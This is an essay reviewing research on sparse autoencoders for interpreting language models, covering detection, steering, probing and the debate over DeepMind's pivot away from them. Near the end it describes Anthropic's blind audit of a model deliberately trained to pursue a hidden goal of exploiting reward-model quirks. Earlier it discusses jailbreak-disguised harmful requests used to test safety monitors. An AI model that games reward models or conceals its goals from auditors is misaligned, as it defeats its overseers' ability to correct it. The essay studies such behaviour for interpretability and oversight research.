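Smith and colleagues described a second way for a dictionary to score well without being readable. The usual score is an average that counts every latent equally, regardless of how often it is active. For example, a dictionary might have 100,000 latents for a layer with 1,000 numbers per token. Of these, 99,000 might each respond to one particular pair of words, about once in a million tokens, and score 0.9. The other 1,000 might be active on every token, do all the reconstruction and score 0. The plain average would be 0.89. Weighting each latent by how often it is active would bring the average below 0.0001, which better reflects what someone would see when looking up the active latents for a sentence. The DeepMind team's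 real SAEs were nowhere near this extreme, but their more frequently active latents tended to be less readable.

### Steering and detecting 500 concepts

The AxBench benchmark tests every method on the same concepts with the same scoring. Wu and colleagues used Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and took their 500 concepts from the automatic descriptions of latents in Gemma Scope. So every concept had a latent that supposedly represented it, which should have favored the SAEs.

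For detection, each method had to tell texts that contained a concept from texts that didn't. For steering, the model answered ordinary instructions while a method pushed it towards the concept. A language model then gave the answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it expressed the concept ($c$), how well it followed the instruction ($i$) and how fluent it was ($f$). The final score is the harmonic mean of the three:

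$$s=\frac{3}{1/c+1/i+1/f}$$

If any of the three marks is zero, the overall score is zero, so a fluent answer that is all about the concept but ignores the question gets nothing. An answer with marks of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5.

| Method | Detection (average AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | | 0.894 |
| Difference of class means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | |
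| SAE, latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The two SAE rows differ only in how the latent was picked, a difference that accounts for about nine tenths of the gap between 0.695 and 0.942. So in most cases the dictionary probably contained a latent that detected the concept fairly well, but the latent's description didn't lead to it. Wu and colleagues cautioned that the quality of the descriptions may have limited the SAEs' performance.

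This is a partial but awkward defence of SAEs, because their appeal was that a person could read the descriptions and pick a latent without collecting labelled examples. Anyone who has labelled examples can instead subtract the model's average activation on examples without the concept from its average on examples with it, which takes seconds and gave a slightly better detector.

The poor steering results are harder to attribute to SAEs. SAEs did worse than the difference of class means, but switching to that method closes only about a tenth of the gap between SAEs and prompting. Most of the shortfall came from pushing activations along a fixed direction, at least as these methods did it. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, later got SAEs close to the benchmark's fine-tuning reference by choosing and labelling latents with a supervised pipeline.

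### 113 tasks under difficult conditions

Kantamneni and colleagues didn't expect SAEs to outperform ordinary classifiers on plentiful, clean data, so they tested harder conditions. They reasoned that a short list of meaningful concepts would help most where an ordinary classifier has too little information. They ran their main experiments on Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core ones on Llama-3.1-8B.

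The baselines were logistic regression, regression after PCA, nearest neighbours (which copies the labels of the most similar training examples), boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents from dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million.

| Condition | Design | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of data | Up to 1,024 training examples | Chosen on 14 of 113 tasks; average AUC fell slightly |
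| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples contain the concept | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half the training labels flipped | No average gain over logistic regression |
| Shifted data | Eight tasks, 300 test texts each | Worse than logistic regression |

Adding a method to the toolkit can lower the average test score because validation scores depend partly on chance. An SAE probe sometimes scores best on the validation data and then does worse than another method on the test data. The selection procedure did choose SAE probes, for as many as 40 of the datasets in the harder conditions.

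The team ran everything at layer 20 because the baselines did best there. This favored the baselines a little, since SAE probes may have done best at a different layer.

Before the main experiments, the team tried all the available SAEs to find good settings. Dictionary size made little difference to detection, and SAEs with more active latents gave better probes. In 2024, researchers had put a lot of compute into larger dictionaries and worked hard to keep the number of active latents small. Having fewer active latents may still make SAEs easier for a person to read, but it made detection worse. A probing test in 2024 would have shown these effects on detection while people were still deciding what to build.

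The team also investigated why SAE probes did badly on shifted data. They first suspected that the probes were relying on irrelevant latents, so they took the top eight latents for three of the tasks and had a language model rank them by relevance from their descriptions. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. This was much less than the probes had lost when the data shifted, and the third task seemed to need all eight latents.

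The other possibility was that the right latents didn't generalise. One task was to tell whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room", and the SAE had a latent described as "mentions of living rooms". Its AUC was 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French. The team translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent was most active on the English version and not active at all on the French one. The latent detected an English phrase, but its description, though correct for every text used to write it, didn't mention the language. This is a problem for readability as well as detection, because a person who trusted the description would have expected the latent to work in French.

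One result was more favorable to SAEs than the team's overall verdict. On the grammar dataset, three language models voted on 1,000 sentences and disagreed with a quarter of the original labels. On the mislabeled sentences, the single grammar latent was right considerably more often than the ordinary probe. The two were about equally accurate overall, so the latent must have been worse on the correctly labeled sentences. The latent is still useful to someone who suspects that the labels are bad, because it makes different mistakes from a classifier trained on them.

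Kantamneni and colleagues described the study as one data point on how useful SAEs are. They noted that even a list of the model's true concepts might give only a mild advantage over ordinary probing.

### Harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B

Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs would later be useful for ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible. They looked for a task that had measurable answers, that other people cared about, and on which SAEs might do better than other methods. They chose detecting harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

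A detector could do well on such a task by looking for alarming words, so the team made the words misleading in both directions. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks. They also turned some harmful-looking requests into harmless ones, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. Then they tested on different sources and different disguises:

| | Training data | Shifted test data |
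|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful), Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), requests that only look harmful, an internal chat dataset |
| Jailbreaks | Three persona or role-play prompts and a string of adversarial characters | Two other prompts |
| Harmless versions | Count the words; ignore this instruction | Repeat in capitals; find synonyms |
| Examples | 4,046 | 3,850 |

The team used another 1,014 examples of the same kind as the training data for validation. Where jailbreaks varied in strength, the team put the weaker ones in the training data to make the shifted test harder.

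The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted data. The best single latent couldn't fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 latents did well on the training data and on new examples of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse on the shifted data, contrary to the team's prediction.

The DeepMind team first suspected that their SAEs were at fault, because they had trained them on ordinary text and harmful intent matters mostly in chat. So they retrained some SAEs from scratch on chat data and fine-tuned others on it. They also tried resetting some of the latents before fine-tuning, so that these could learn something new, and adding the probe's own training prompts to the fine-tuning data. Training on chat data closed only about half the gap, and the variations made no clear difference. Because the team that had built the SAEs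 tried this hard to improve them, the result is harder to blame on undertrained SAEs than a loss would have been in 2023.

The most informative experiment is one the team presented as a side check. They trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations and compared it with a probe trained on the activations themselves. The reconstruction probe isn't limited to a few latents, so if it does worse, the reconstruction has lost relevant information.

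On data like the validation set, using the SAE reconstruction lowered AUC by only 0.0018. On the shifted data it lowered AUC by 0.048 with the original SAEs and 0.039 with the fine-tuned ones. A drop of 0.048 from 0.999 leaves an AUC of about 0.951, so the chance that a harmless request scores higher than a harmful one rises from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20. The information the SAE lost mattered mainly on unfamiliar data, where a safety monitor most needs to work. This counts against the claim that the dictionary is a complete list of the model's concepts.

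A drawback of the task was that the linear probe scored 0.999, so an SAE could at best tie with it. The team would have found a near tie encouraging. It was surprised by how strong the baseline was, and couldn't have known this beforehand. It concluded that linear probes could monitor the most capable models for unsafe behavior with little compute. The team didn't need an SAE to learn that, and would have learned it sooner if it had run the comparison earlier.

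Smith and colleagues offered four explanations for the loss:

- "Harmful intent", as the datasets define it, may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts. Even a perfect SAE would then do badly with a short list.
- The SAEs may have learned the right concepts in a blurred form.
- Some of the needed concepts may be missing from the dictionary.
- The dictionary may represent accidental patterns just as cleanly as real ones, so that a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the real ones.

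They guessed that the cause was a mixture of these explanations. Better training could fix the second and third, but the first would be a limit of the approach. The reconstruction check suggests that the second or third was at least partly responsible, because if only the first were true, a probe on the reconstruction would have performed no worse.

### Flaws in the dataset

The SAEs had one success in this project before the main comparison began, when they helped reveal a flaw in the datasets. In an early version of the experiment, the team ranked the latents by how differently they behaved on harmful and harmless requests. One of the top latents was for question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a classifier could have done well by checking for a question mark. The team also found and removed differences in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket.

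People had hoped SAEs would do this kind of thing. Nobody was looking for question marks, and the team wrote that without SAEs, it wasn't clear they would ever have noticed them, short of reading the data by hand. The comparison also understated what SAEs had contributed, because the SAE had helped to clean the data that the linear probe learned from. If the flaws had stayed in the data, the probe would presumably have learned them too and done worse on the shifted test.

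It is less clear how much of this needs an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues had also found their punctuation problem through an SAE latent, but an ordinary probe then led them to the same conclusion. Smith and colleagues thought they too could plausibly have managed without SAEs, given more time. Nobody compared how long the two approaches took. SAEs probably sped up an inspection that was possible without them but easy to skip.

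Smith and colleagues also noticed that the SAE doesn't have to be trained on the model being monitored. The flaws are in the dataset, so an SAE on a small public model could find them, with little compute, before anyone trains a probe on a large model. But the original hope was to learn what a model is computing, and this use only reveals something about a collection of texts.

### Why DeepMind changed course

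Smith and colleagues called their results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They gave several other reasons for pivoting. Kantamneni and colleagues had found no gain from SAEs across many classification tasks. Farrell and colleagues had found SAEs worse than fine-tuning for removing dangerous knowledge, and Wu and colleagues had found them worse than simple methods for steering. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had recently found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

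Other results were favorable, but Smith and colleagues thought that those with clear baselines mostly concerned narrow or contrived cases. They cited work on stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a simple concept that an SAE probably captures easily. They saw more promise in using SAEs to audit models and to suggest hypotheses about labelled text.

They didn't think any single loss was strong evidence, since nobody yet knew which tasks suited SAEs. But they argued that the losses together mattered, because if SAEs were a large step forward, it shouldn't have been so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat the baselines.

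To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a method that was a large step forward would win half of such comparisons, and a merely decent one would win a tenth. A single loss is then 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely with the decent method, which should shift someone's opinion only a little. Four losses in a row are $1.8^4 \approx 10.5$ times as likely with the decent method.

That multiplication is valid only if the four results are independent, and they weren't quite. The unlearning, steering, probing and harmful-intent studies all relied mainly on Gemma Scope, DeepMind's collection of SAEs, so a flaw particular to that collection would have produced all four losses. Some of the studies also shared researchers. Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both probing projects, and Conmy worked on the unlearning and harmful-intent studies. However, Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results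 with separately trained SAEs on Llama, and Wu and colleagues were a different group with no SAE programme to defend or abandon. The real factor is still probably below ten.

Smith and colleagues also had reasons that didn't come from comparisons. By early 2025 researchers had documented several faults in SAEs. One was feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept fails to activate on some examples because a more specific latent activates instead. Researchers also found that some latents merge several concepts, some concepts have no latent, and some latents fail to activate on many texts that fit their descriptions. The last problem is easy to overlook because a description based on the texts that activate a latent doesn't show which other texts should have activated it.

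So the team stopped treating SAE research as a priority, and speculated that the interpretability community was "somewhat over invested in SAEs". It no longer expected SAEs to transform the rest of the field, which had been the best reason for investing so much. It planned to move to other work:

- comparing a model before and after a change in training
- interpreting models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive
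- interpreting models that reason at length before they answer

The decision was narrower than some readers thought. Smith and colleagues wrote that they would keep SAEs in their toolkit, that others should keep studying them, and that they might return to SAE research if someone made progress on the main faults. They wanted less work on the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, and more on diagnosing a known fault, fixing it and checking that the fix worked. They pointed to Matryoshka SAEs, which modestly change the training loss and seemed to reduce absorption a good deal.

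In the same post, they also introduced a sparsity penalty that removes latents active on more than about a tenth of tokens. They weren't sure it was an improvement, partly because they hadn't tested it on steering or probing.

### Marks and Nanda on what a loss means

The post set off an exchange on X, which Marks copied into the comments. Tom McGrath, another interpretability researcher, wrote that he cared about unsupervised methods because they were the only way to learn something new. Nanda replied that people had originally hoped SAEs would not only turn up unknown things but also represent each concept crisply and break activations down completely. He still found the first hope promising, and said the DeepMind team had tested the other two.

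Marks disagreed that it had. His main objection was that a sparse probe may do no better than a linear probe even with a perfect SAE. He also saw no very strong reason to have expected interpretability to help on this task.

A small calculation supports him by showing that a sparse probe can do much worse than a linear probe even when the SAE is perfect. Suppose a perfect SAE has 100 latents that bear on harm. Each is on half the time, independently of the others, and a request is harmful if more than half of them are on. A linear probe on the activations can count how many of the 100 are on and always be right. A sparse probe that may use only 20 of them has an AUC of about 0.7.

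The example doesn't match all of Smith and colleagues' results, because about 20 latents were enough on data like the training data. Those latents may have relied on patterns that held only in such data. Either way, the sparse probes' worse performance doesn't by itself show that the dictionary was bad.

Nanda answered that this experiment alone hadn't changed his mind. The other failed applications, the known faults and the shortage of convincing successes also contributed, though he admitted that this experiment was the most emotionally salient factor. He also argued that if the case for SAEs is that they are useful, they should be useful for things people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been happy with SAE probes that were slightly worse than linear probes, but he thought a large gap meant that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, "whether because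 harmful intent isn't a true concept, or because our SAEs suck".

Marks and Nanda were answering different questions. Marks is right that sparse probing can't settle whether the SAE split the activations correctly. But Nanda was asking whether someone who needs a detector should use an SAE, and he is right that a large gap counts against SAEs there, whatever the reason for the loss. The claim that SAEs detect concepts better was always about this second question.

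The test of the reconstruction also avoids Marks's objection, because it requires no assumption about sparse classifiers. If an SAE left nothing out, its reconstruction would equal the activation, and a probe would do equally well on either. The probe did worse on the reconstruction, so these SAEs fell short of the complete breakdown that Nanda had mentioned.

Marks thought a fairer test would have people discard irrelevant latents first. Kantamneni and colleagues' experiment with the ranked latents came close to this, but used a language model instead of a person. Discarding latents this way helped a little on two of the three tasks. Three tasks with eight latents each are too few to settle whether Marks's version would work, but a careful reader would have kept the "living room" latent, which shows one way it can fail.

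He also argued that when a method from outside interpretability wins, people should conclude that the task didn't need interpretability, rather than become more pessimistic about SAEs in particular. He counted linear probes as such a method when people use them only as classifiers. By the same logic, prompting's win in AxBench is mostly evidence about steering through activations in general. Faults such as poor reconstruction, by contrast, count against SAEs specifically. Conmy largely agreed and said that he had become less optimistic about interpretability more broadly, but he still thought that SAEs were underperforming relative to the field's investment in them.

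In the thread, one of Nanda's colleagues wrote that he now thought of SAEs as an ordinary unsupervised technique, like a clustering algorithm. He considered them handy for a first look at a model or dataset, but said that they often divide things up in unhelpful ways and that a supervised method will probably do better once someone has a hypothesis. Marks replied that he had been using SAEs that way all along and hadn't fully realized that many people, perhaps most, were excited about them as a step towards a complete and accurate list of a model's features. He agreed that those people probably did need to change their views a lot.

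Marks himself attributed only about 35% of interpretability's value to finding problems nobody had anticipated. He saw more value in cases where people know what they want to remove from a model's reasoning but have no data that isolates it. His example was separating "tell the human what they think is correct" from "tell the human what I think is correct", which give the same answer whenever the human is right. Another participant doubted this would come up often, because anyone willing to put serious effort into interpretability could use that effort to create the data instead.

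A commenter pointed out that the DeepMind team's labels followed a human definition of harmful intent, while the model might use a slightly different concept, which the commenter called "schmarmful". An SAE that found the model's concept would lose to a linear probe trained on the human labels, even though the SAE described the model more accurately. The commenter suggested a test that none of the four teams had tried, which was to predict something the model does, such as whether it will refuse a request it has only partly read.

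## Since March 2025: results for and against the method

A team that had tested SAEs on detection and steering in 2023 would probably have got bad results, much like those others got in early 2025. Later work helps to show whether the team should have trusted those results. Some researchers have found evidence that SAEs miss many of a model's concepts even under good conditions, which makes an early negative verdict look correct. Others trace the poor results to things the team could have changed, such as how it picked latents, or argue that detection and steering were the wrong uses to test.

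### Partly random dictionaries

Heap and colleagues had trained ordinary SAEs on language models with random weights. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did the reverse. They kept the trained language model, made part of the SAE random, and checked how far its scores fell. If the usual scores measure whether an SAE has learned the model's concepts, an SAE that can hardly learn anything should do much worse. They built three controls:

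- *Random decoder.* Every latent's direction stays at its random starting value, and only the encoder learns.
- *Nearly random decoder.* The directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- *Random encoder.* The encoder's weights stay random, so chance decides what each latent responds to. Only the decoder and the thresholds for switching on learn.

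The second control tracked an SAE during training. After 5% of the training steps, the SAE already explained 80% of the variance in the activations, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions had hardly changed.

The team trained all of these on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, then ran the standard tests. The readability test is automated. The probing test uses the single latent that best separates texts with a concept from texts without it. The editing test swaps latent values between, for example, "Paris" and "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

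The best controls scored 0.87 on readability against 0.90 for trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. These comparisons are somewhat generous to the controls, because they take whichever control did best on each test. For one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, the full results look like this:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
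|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Nearly random decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No control matches trained SAEs on every task. The random decoder comes close on probing but falls well behind on editing, and the nearly random decoder does the opposite. Across all the models and designs tested, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. Each comparison used only three training runs, so the lack of a significant difference in the remaining comparisons, roughly a third, is weak evidence that the methods perform equally well.

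The nearly random decoder can also partly match the model's concepts. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a similarity of about 0.6 with a concept. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that practically no concept lies within the region these latents can reach, but this rules out only a close match, and a partial match may be enough for editing. When they required a similarity of at least 0.95 with the starting point, which still allows a similarity of about 0.3 with a concept, the editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681.

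The random decoder is the cleaner control because its directions stay fixed during training. Even so, some of its single latents were nearly as good at detection as those of a trained SAE. The team attributes this to chance, since with tens of thousands of latents, a few will line up with almost any concept. OpenAI's 2024 probe score had the same weakness.

Korznikov and colleagues also planted known features in artificial data, as Conjecture's team had done in 2022 with much better results. Conjecture used twice as many features as dimensions, while Korznikov's team used 32 times as many (3,200 features in 100 dimensions) to match the ratio of latents to dimensions in their SAEs for real models. About 20 features were active in each data point, and the team gave every SAE the right number of latents and the right sparsity. In the more realistic version, where some features were far more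 common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the planted features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth, which keeps the top *k* latents for each input, recovered 43%.

This test is harsh in a way that the matching ratio hides. Suppose 20 random directions are active at strength 1 in 100 dimensions. The dot product of the activation with any inactive direction is then random noise with a standard deviation of

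$$\sqrt{20/100}\approx 0.45$$

About 40 of the 3,180 inactive directions will look at least as strong as a typical active one. For the team's Gemma SAEs, with 2,304 dimensions and 160 of 73,728 latents active, the same calculation gives only about five. So if the model's concepts were random directions, they would be much easier to tell apart than the planted ones. But real concepts occur together in complicated ways that the artificial data left out, and the team expects this would make recovery harder. The task was also possible, since the top-*k* design recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common.

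The results on artificial data mostly support an early "no". A safety monitor is likely to need rare concepts, and these SAEs missed nearly all the rare features while scoring respectably on reconstruction. The random controls mainly show that the earlier successes were weak evidence for SAEs, rather than that SAEs fail. Each dictionary took about 12 hours to train on one GPU, so a team in 2023 could have run a similar control. Its trained SAE would probably have beaten the control by a small margin, which would have been a good reason to distrust high readability scores but not to abandon the method. Korznikov and colleagues similarly call their findings a critique of how people evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

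### Choosing latents that steer

The replies on steering are more favorable to SAEs. In AxBench, which chose latents by descriptions of the texts that activate them, SAEs steered worse than simple methods. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued that this is the wrong way to choose latents, since a latent can respond to a concept in the input but have little effect on the output.

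One of their examples is a latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 that responds to the word "primary". Turning it up moderately did nothing useful. Turning it up a lot made the model write "school" over and over, as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. By contrast, turning up a latent for "hair" in layer 22 by the right amount made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

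To tell the two kinds apart, Arad and colleagues gave each latent an output score:

1. Pass the latent's decoder direction through the last step of the model, the one that turns activations into predictions, and list the 20 tokens it promotes most.
2. Run the model on a neutral prompt ("In my experience,") with the latent turned up strongly.
3. Measure how much likelier the listed tokens have become.

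For step 3, let $p$ be the probability of the highest-ranked listed token, $r$ its rank and $V$ the size of the vocabulary. The score is the change in

$$\left(1-\frac{r}{V}\right)p$$

when the latent is turned up. It takes about six seconds per latent and needs no labelled examples. High scores mostly turned up in later layers, and few latents scored highly both on this and on a matching score for the input.

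The team then reran AxBench's steering test on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, keeping only latents above a minimum output score. The other methods' figures are those that AxBench had published:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (AxBench) | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning (AxBench) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference of class means (AxBench) | 0.322 | 0.158 |
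| SAE (AxBench) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, all latents (Arad and colleagues) | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 (Arad and colleagues) | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The score in the final row is about three times the AxBench score for SAEs, but filtering accounts for only part of the increase. Arad and colleagues got higher scores even before filtering. They sampled their own instructions, because AxBench's team had not released theirs, and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge. At layer 31, most of the improvement came from these changes in the setup. Some of the gain over the other methods could therefore come from a judge that gives higher scores.

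The filter also limits the SAE average to concepts whose latents passed, while the published figures for the other methods cover all concepts. Suppose SAE steering scores 1 on four of ten concepts and 0 on the other six, while fine-tuning scores 0.6 on all ten. The SAE averages 0.4 without a filter, which is worse than fine-tuning, and 1 with a filter that keeps only the four, which is much better. The filter doesn't improve SAE steering on the other six concepts. But someone who used the SAE for the four and fine-tuning for the rest would average 0.76 across all ten, better than either method alone. So the filter is useful in practice, even though the comparison in the table overstates its benefit.

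In May 2026 Jørgensen and Hansen went further, claiming in their title that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". AxBench's team had started from the descriptions already attached to latents. Jørgensen and Hansen started from posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They looked for latents whose activity predicted each tag, dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with a low output score, and kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. They then tuned the steering strength separately for each pair, whereas AxBench, by their account, had used one strength for all latents.

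With tags from several of the sites, steering matched the LoRA result reported in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen acknowledge that prompting still did better, and describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" to the model, more useful in research than in a product.

They reran prompting on the new tags, and it scored higher than it had on AxBench's descriptions, perhaps because a tag like "baseball" is easier to follow than an automatic description. The comparison is incomplete because they did not rerun LoRA or the difference of class means, which might have improved for the same reason. This version of SAE steering also relies on tagged posts, so it loses the advantage of not needing labels.

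Nobody seems to have settled how to choose the latents. When Jørgensen and Hansen removed the output score from their pipeline, the results got only modestly worse, so most of the performance probably came from the labelled data. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents most strongly correlated with a behavior are not the best choice either. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, found that the arrangement of decoder directions partly predicts how strongly a latent must be steered to get a given effect, which could save some trial and error. They call the evidence preliminary, and the prediction weakened in deeper layers.

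A steering test in 2023 would probably have made SAEs look worse than they were, because a team would naturally have picked latents by their descriptions. Its comparison with prompting would have been accurate, at least on a model trained to follow instructions. Picking latents by output score would already have been feasible, since the technique in step 1 of the score dates from 2020. Arad and colleagues published this fix four months after AxBench showed that one was needed.

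### A flaw in training

A training fault would be a better excuse for SAEs' poor early results, because even a well-designed test would then have been run on badly trained SAEs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) describes such a fault. At a few tokens, often the first in a text, a few of the numbers in a model's activations are enormous. Models use these to manage where attention goes. Because the numbers are so large, a single direction can account for 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers.

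This distorts the usual reconstruction score, since an SAE that captures the dominant direction looks excellent whatever it does with the rest. If $w$ is the share of variance along that direction, and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

$$\frac{\text{error on everything else}}{\text{reported error}}\approx\frac{1}{1-w}$$

In GPT-2, where $w$ is about 0.97, a reported error of 1% means that the SAE misses about a third of the variance outside the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction.

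The second effect is on which latents look important. Researchers often rank latents by how much worse the model performs when they remove each one. In five models, between 43 and 48 of the 50 most important latents, on average, had no match in an SAE trained from another random start. For 50 latents picked at random, the average was 19 to 27.

For example, an SAE can reconstruct the dominant direction with one latent that points straight along it at strength 1, or with two latents that lean 60° to opposite sides, each at strength 1, because their sideways parts cancel. Both reconstructions are perfect. If the design only limits how many latents are active, the single latent's only advantage is that it frees a place for another latent, so each training run ends up with a different set of leaning latents. A penalty on the latents' strengths favors the single latent, because its total strength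 is 1 rather than 2.

The SAEs of 2023 used that penalty, which researchers later moved away from, partly because of shrinkage. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs of this older type, and in every model they tried, 95 to 100% of the top 50 latents had a match in other runs. The newer top-*k* SAEs did far worse in the affected models. So a team testing SAEs in 2023 would probably have avoided the unstable latents, but would still have gotten a misleading reconstruction score.

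The fix is to remove the dominant direction from the activations, train the SAE on the remainder, and add the direction back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top latents with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It also improved reconstruction of the remainder, by a third in Qwen and by less than 5% elsewhere. With an existing SAE, excluding from the ranking the latents that lean towards the dominant direction gives most of the gain in stability.

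This flaw doesn't explain the main negative results, which came mostly from Gemma 2 models with Gemma Scope dictionaries. Of the ten models Delisle and Tan studied, the two Gemma 2 models were the least affected, and their top latents were already stable. In Gemma Scope, the error outside the dominant direction is only a few percent larger than the reported error. The strongest evidence comes from four text classification tasks on which Delisle and Tan compared old and repaired SAEs. Average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every model, including the badly affected ones, so the flaw was not the cause of the SAEs' detection losses in 2025.

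Steering results varied between models. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model between "is" and "are" by changing five latents chosen from the 50 most important. On Pythia-1.4B, this never worked with the original ranking but worked 37.5% of the time with repaired SAEs. The success rate rose from 0 to about 7% on GPT-2 and stayed at 64 to 65% on Gemma-2-2B. A steering test that picked latents by importance could therefore have scored zero on some models for reasons that had little to do with whether SAEs can steer.

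This makes me less sure about some of the older tests on small models. In 2024, Chaudhary and Geiger got a negative result when they tried to change a city's country without changing its continent. They used GPT-2 small, and GPT-2 is one of the badly affected models. Their SAEs may not have had the flaw, since some public SAEs for GPT-2 scale the activations in a way that mostly removes it. The film-review test of 2023 may also have been affected. Two latents were active on every review, which is roughly what I would expect if the SAE had learned a dominant direction and little else. That is a guess, and checking it would take an afternoon.

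Unusually large activation values also cause another old problem, dead latents. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with identical settings on different networks. Almost no latents died on GPT-2, but over 70% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins. When some numbers in the activations have a large average, latents that point away from that average start out negative and don't switch on. They can recover once the SAE's offsets have learned the average, but with severe outliers this takes too long. A team that saw most of its latents die could reasonably have blamed its training recipe rather than the method, and for some networks it would have been right.

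### Discovery and known concepts

The remaining defence of SAEs is that they are useful for discovering unknown concepts, despite the negative results. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that the negative results all come from using SAEs to act on known concepts, and the successes from using them to discover unknown ones.

Their first positive example is hypothesis generation, which starts from a set of texts with some outcome attached, such as news headlines and how much engagement each one got. The method has three steps:

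1. Train an SAE on embeddings of the texts, the lists of numbers by which a model represents each text's meaning.
2. Select the latents that predict the outcome.
3. Have a language model describe those latents, so that each becomes a hypothesis such as "headlines about protests get more engagement".

The SAE procedure beat several baselines, including asking a language model for hypotheses, topic modelling, and running the same procedure on the embeddings without an SAE. It produced more statistically significant hypotheses, and human raters found them more helpful. Critics had been asking since 2023 for this kind of comparison with baselines on a task that people outside interpretability care about.

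The second example is Anthropic's work on tracing how a model reaches an answer. When the model was asked for a rhyming couplet, a unit for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". The model seemed to be planning the rhyme in advance, and experiments that intervened on it supported this. But Anthropic used transcoders, a close relative of SAEs, and Peng and colleagues report no attempt to find the same thing with a rival method.

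Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs should do relatively well here because there are few ways to produce a list of candidate concepts, but many good ways to act on a concept once someone has named it. Prompting, for instance, steers models well because developers train them to follow instructions, but a prompt has to mention the concept.

The other reason is that an unreliable latent wastes a little time in discovery, while in detection it causes a wrong answer. A latent that misses half the headlines about protests is a bad detector, but it can still be a fine source of hypotheses, because someone can then check all the headlines to see whether those about protests get more engagement. I find this the more convincing of the two reasons, because it explains how SAEs could be useful despite all the faults documented by early 2025.

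Peng and colleagues' distinction between discovering unknown concepts and acting on known ones is less clean than it looks in their table of results. The work on steering shows that SAEs can improve at acting on known concepts, as Peng and colleagues briefly acknowledge. Discovering a pattern in a set of headlines, like DeepMind's discovery of the question marks in its data, also reveals nothing directly about what a language model computes. And hypothesis generation may not need the model's true concepts. A dictionary might be enough if its latents are readable and divide the texts in some useful way, and Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random dictionaries can be quite readable. Peng and colleagues don't list such a dictionary among the rival methods, so it is unclear how much of the success depends on what the SAE learned.

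### The blind audit

A case that Peng and colleagues did not use to draw the distinction is a better test of it. In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They had trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, getting high scores from reward models even when that meant doing something silly. Reward models are the systems that score a model's answers during training. Part of the training used invented documents that described the reward models' quirks.

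Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model. The three that had its weights and training data worked out the goal, with SAEs among their tools. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find the goal.

This is discovery in Peng and colleagues' sense, and SAEs helped, as the distinction predicts. It also predicts that other methods should struggle to come up with candidates, but semantic search of the training data, which finds documents by meaning rather than exact words, also did well. A search needs a query, so the auditor has to suspect something, but a vague suspicion was probably enough here because the training data contained documents that discussed the quirks openly.

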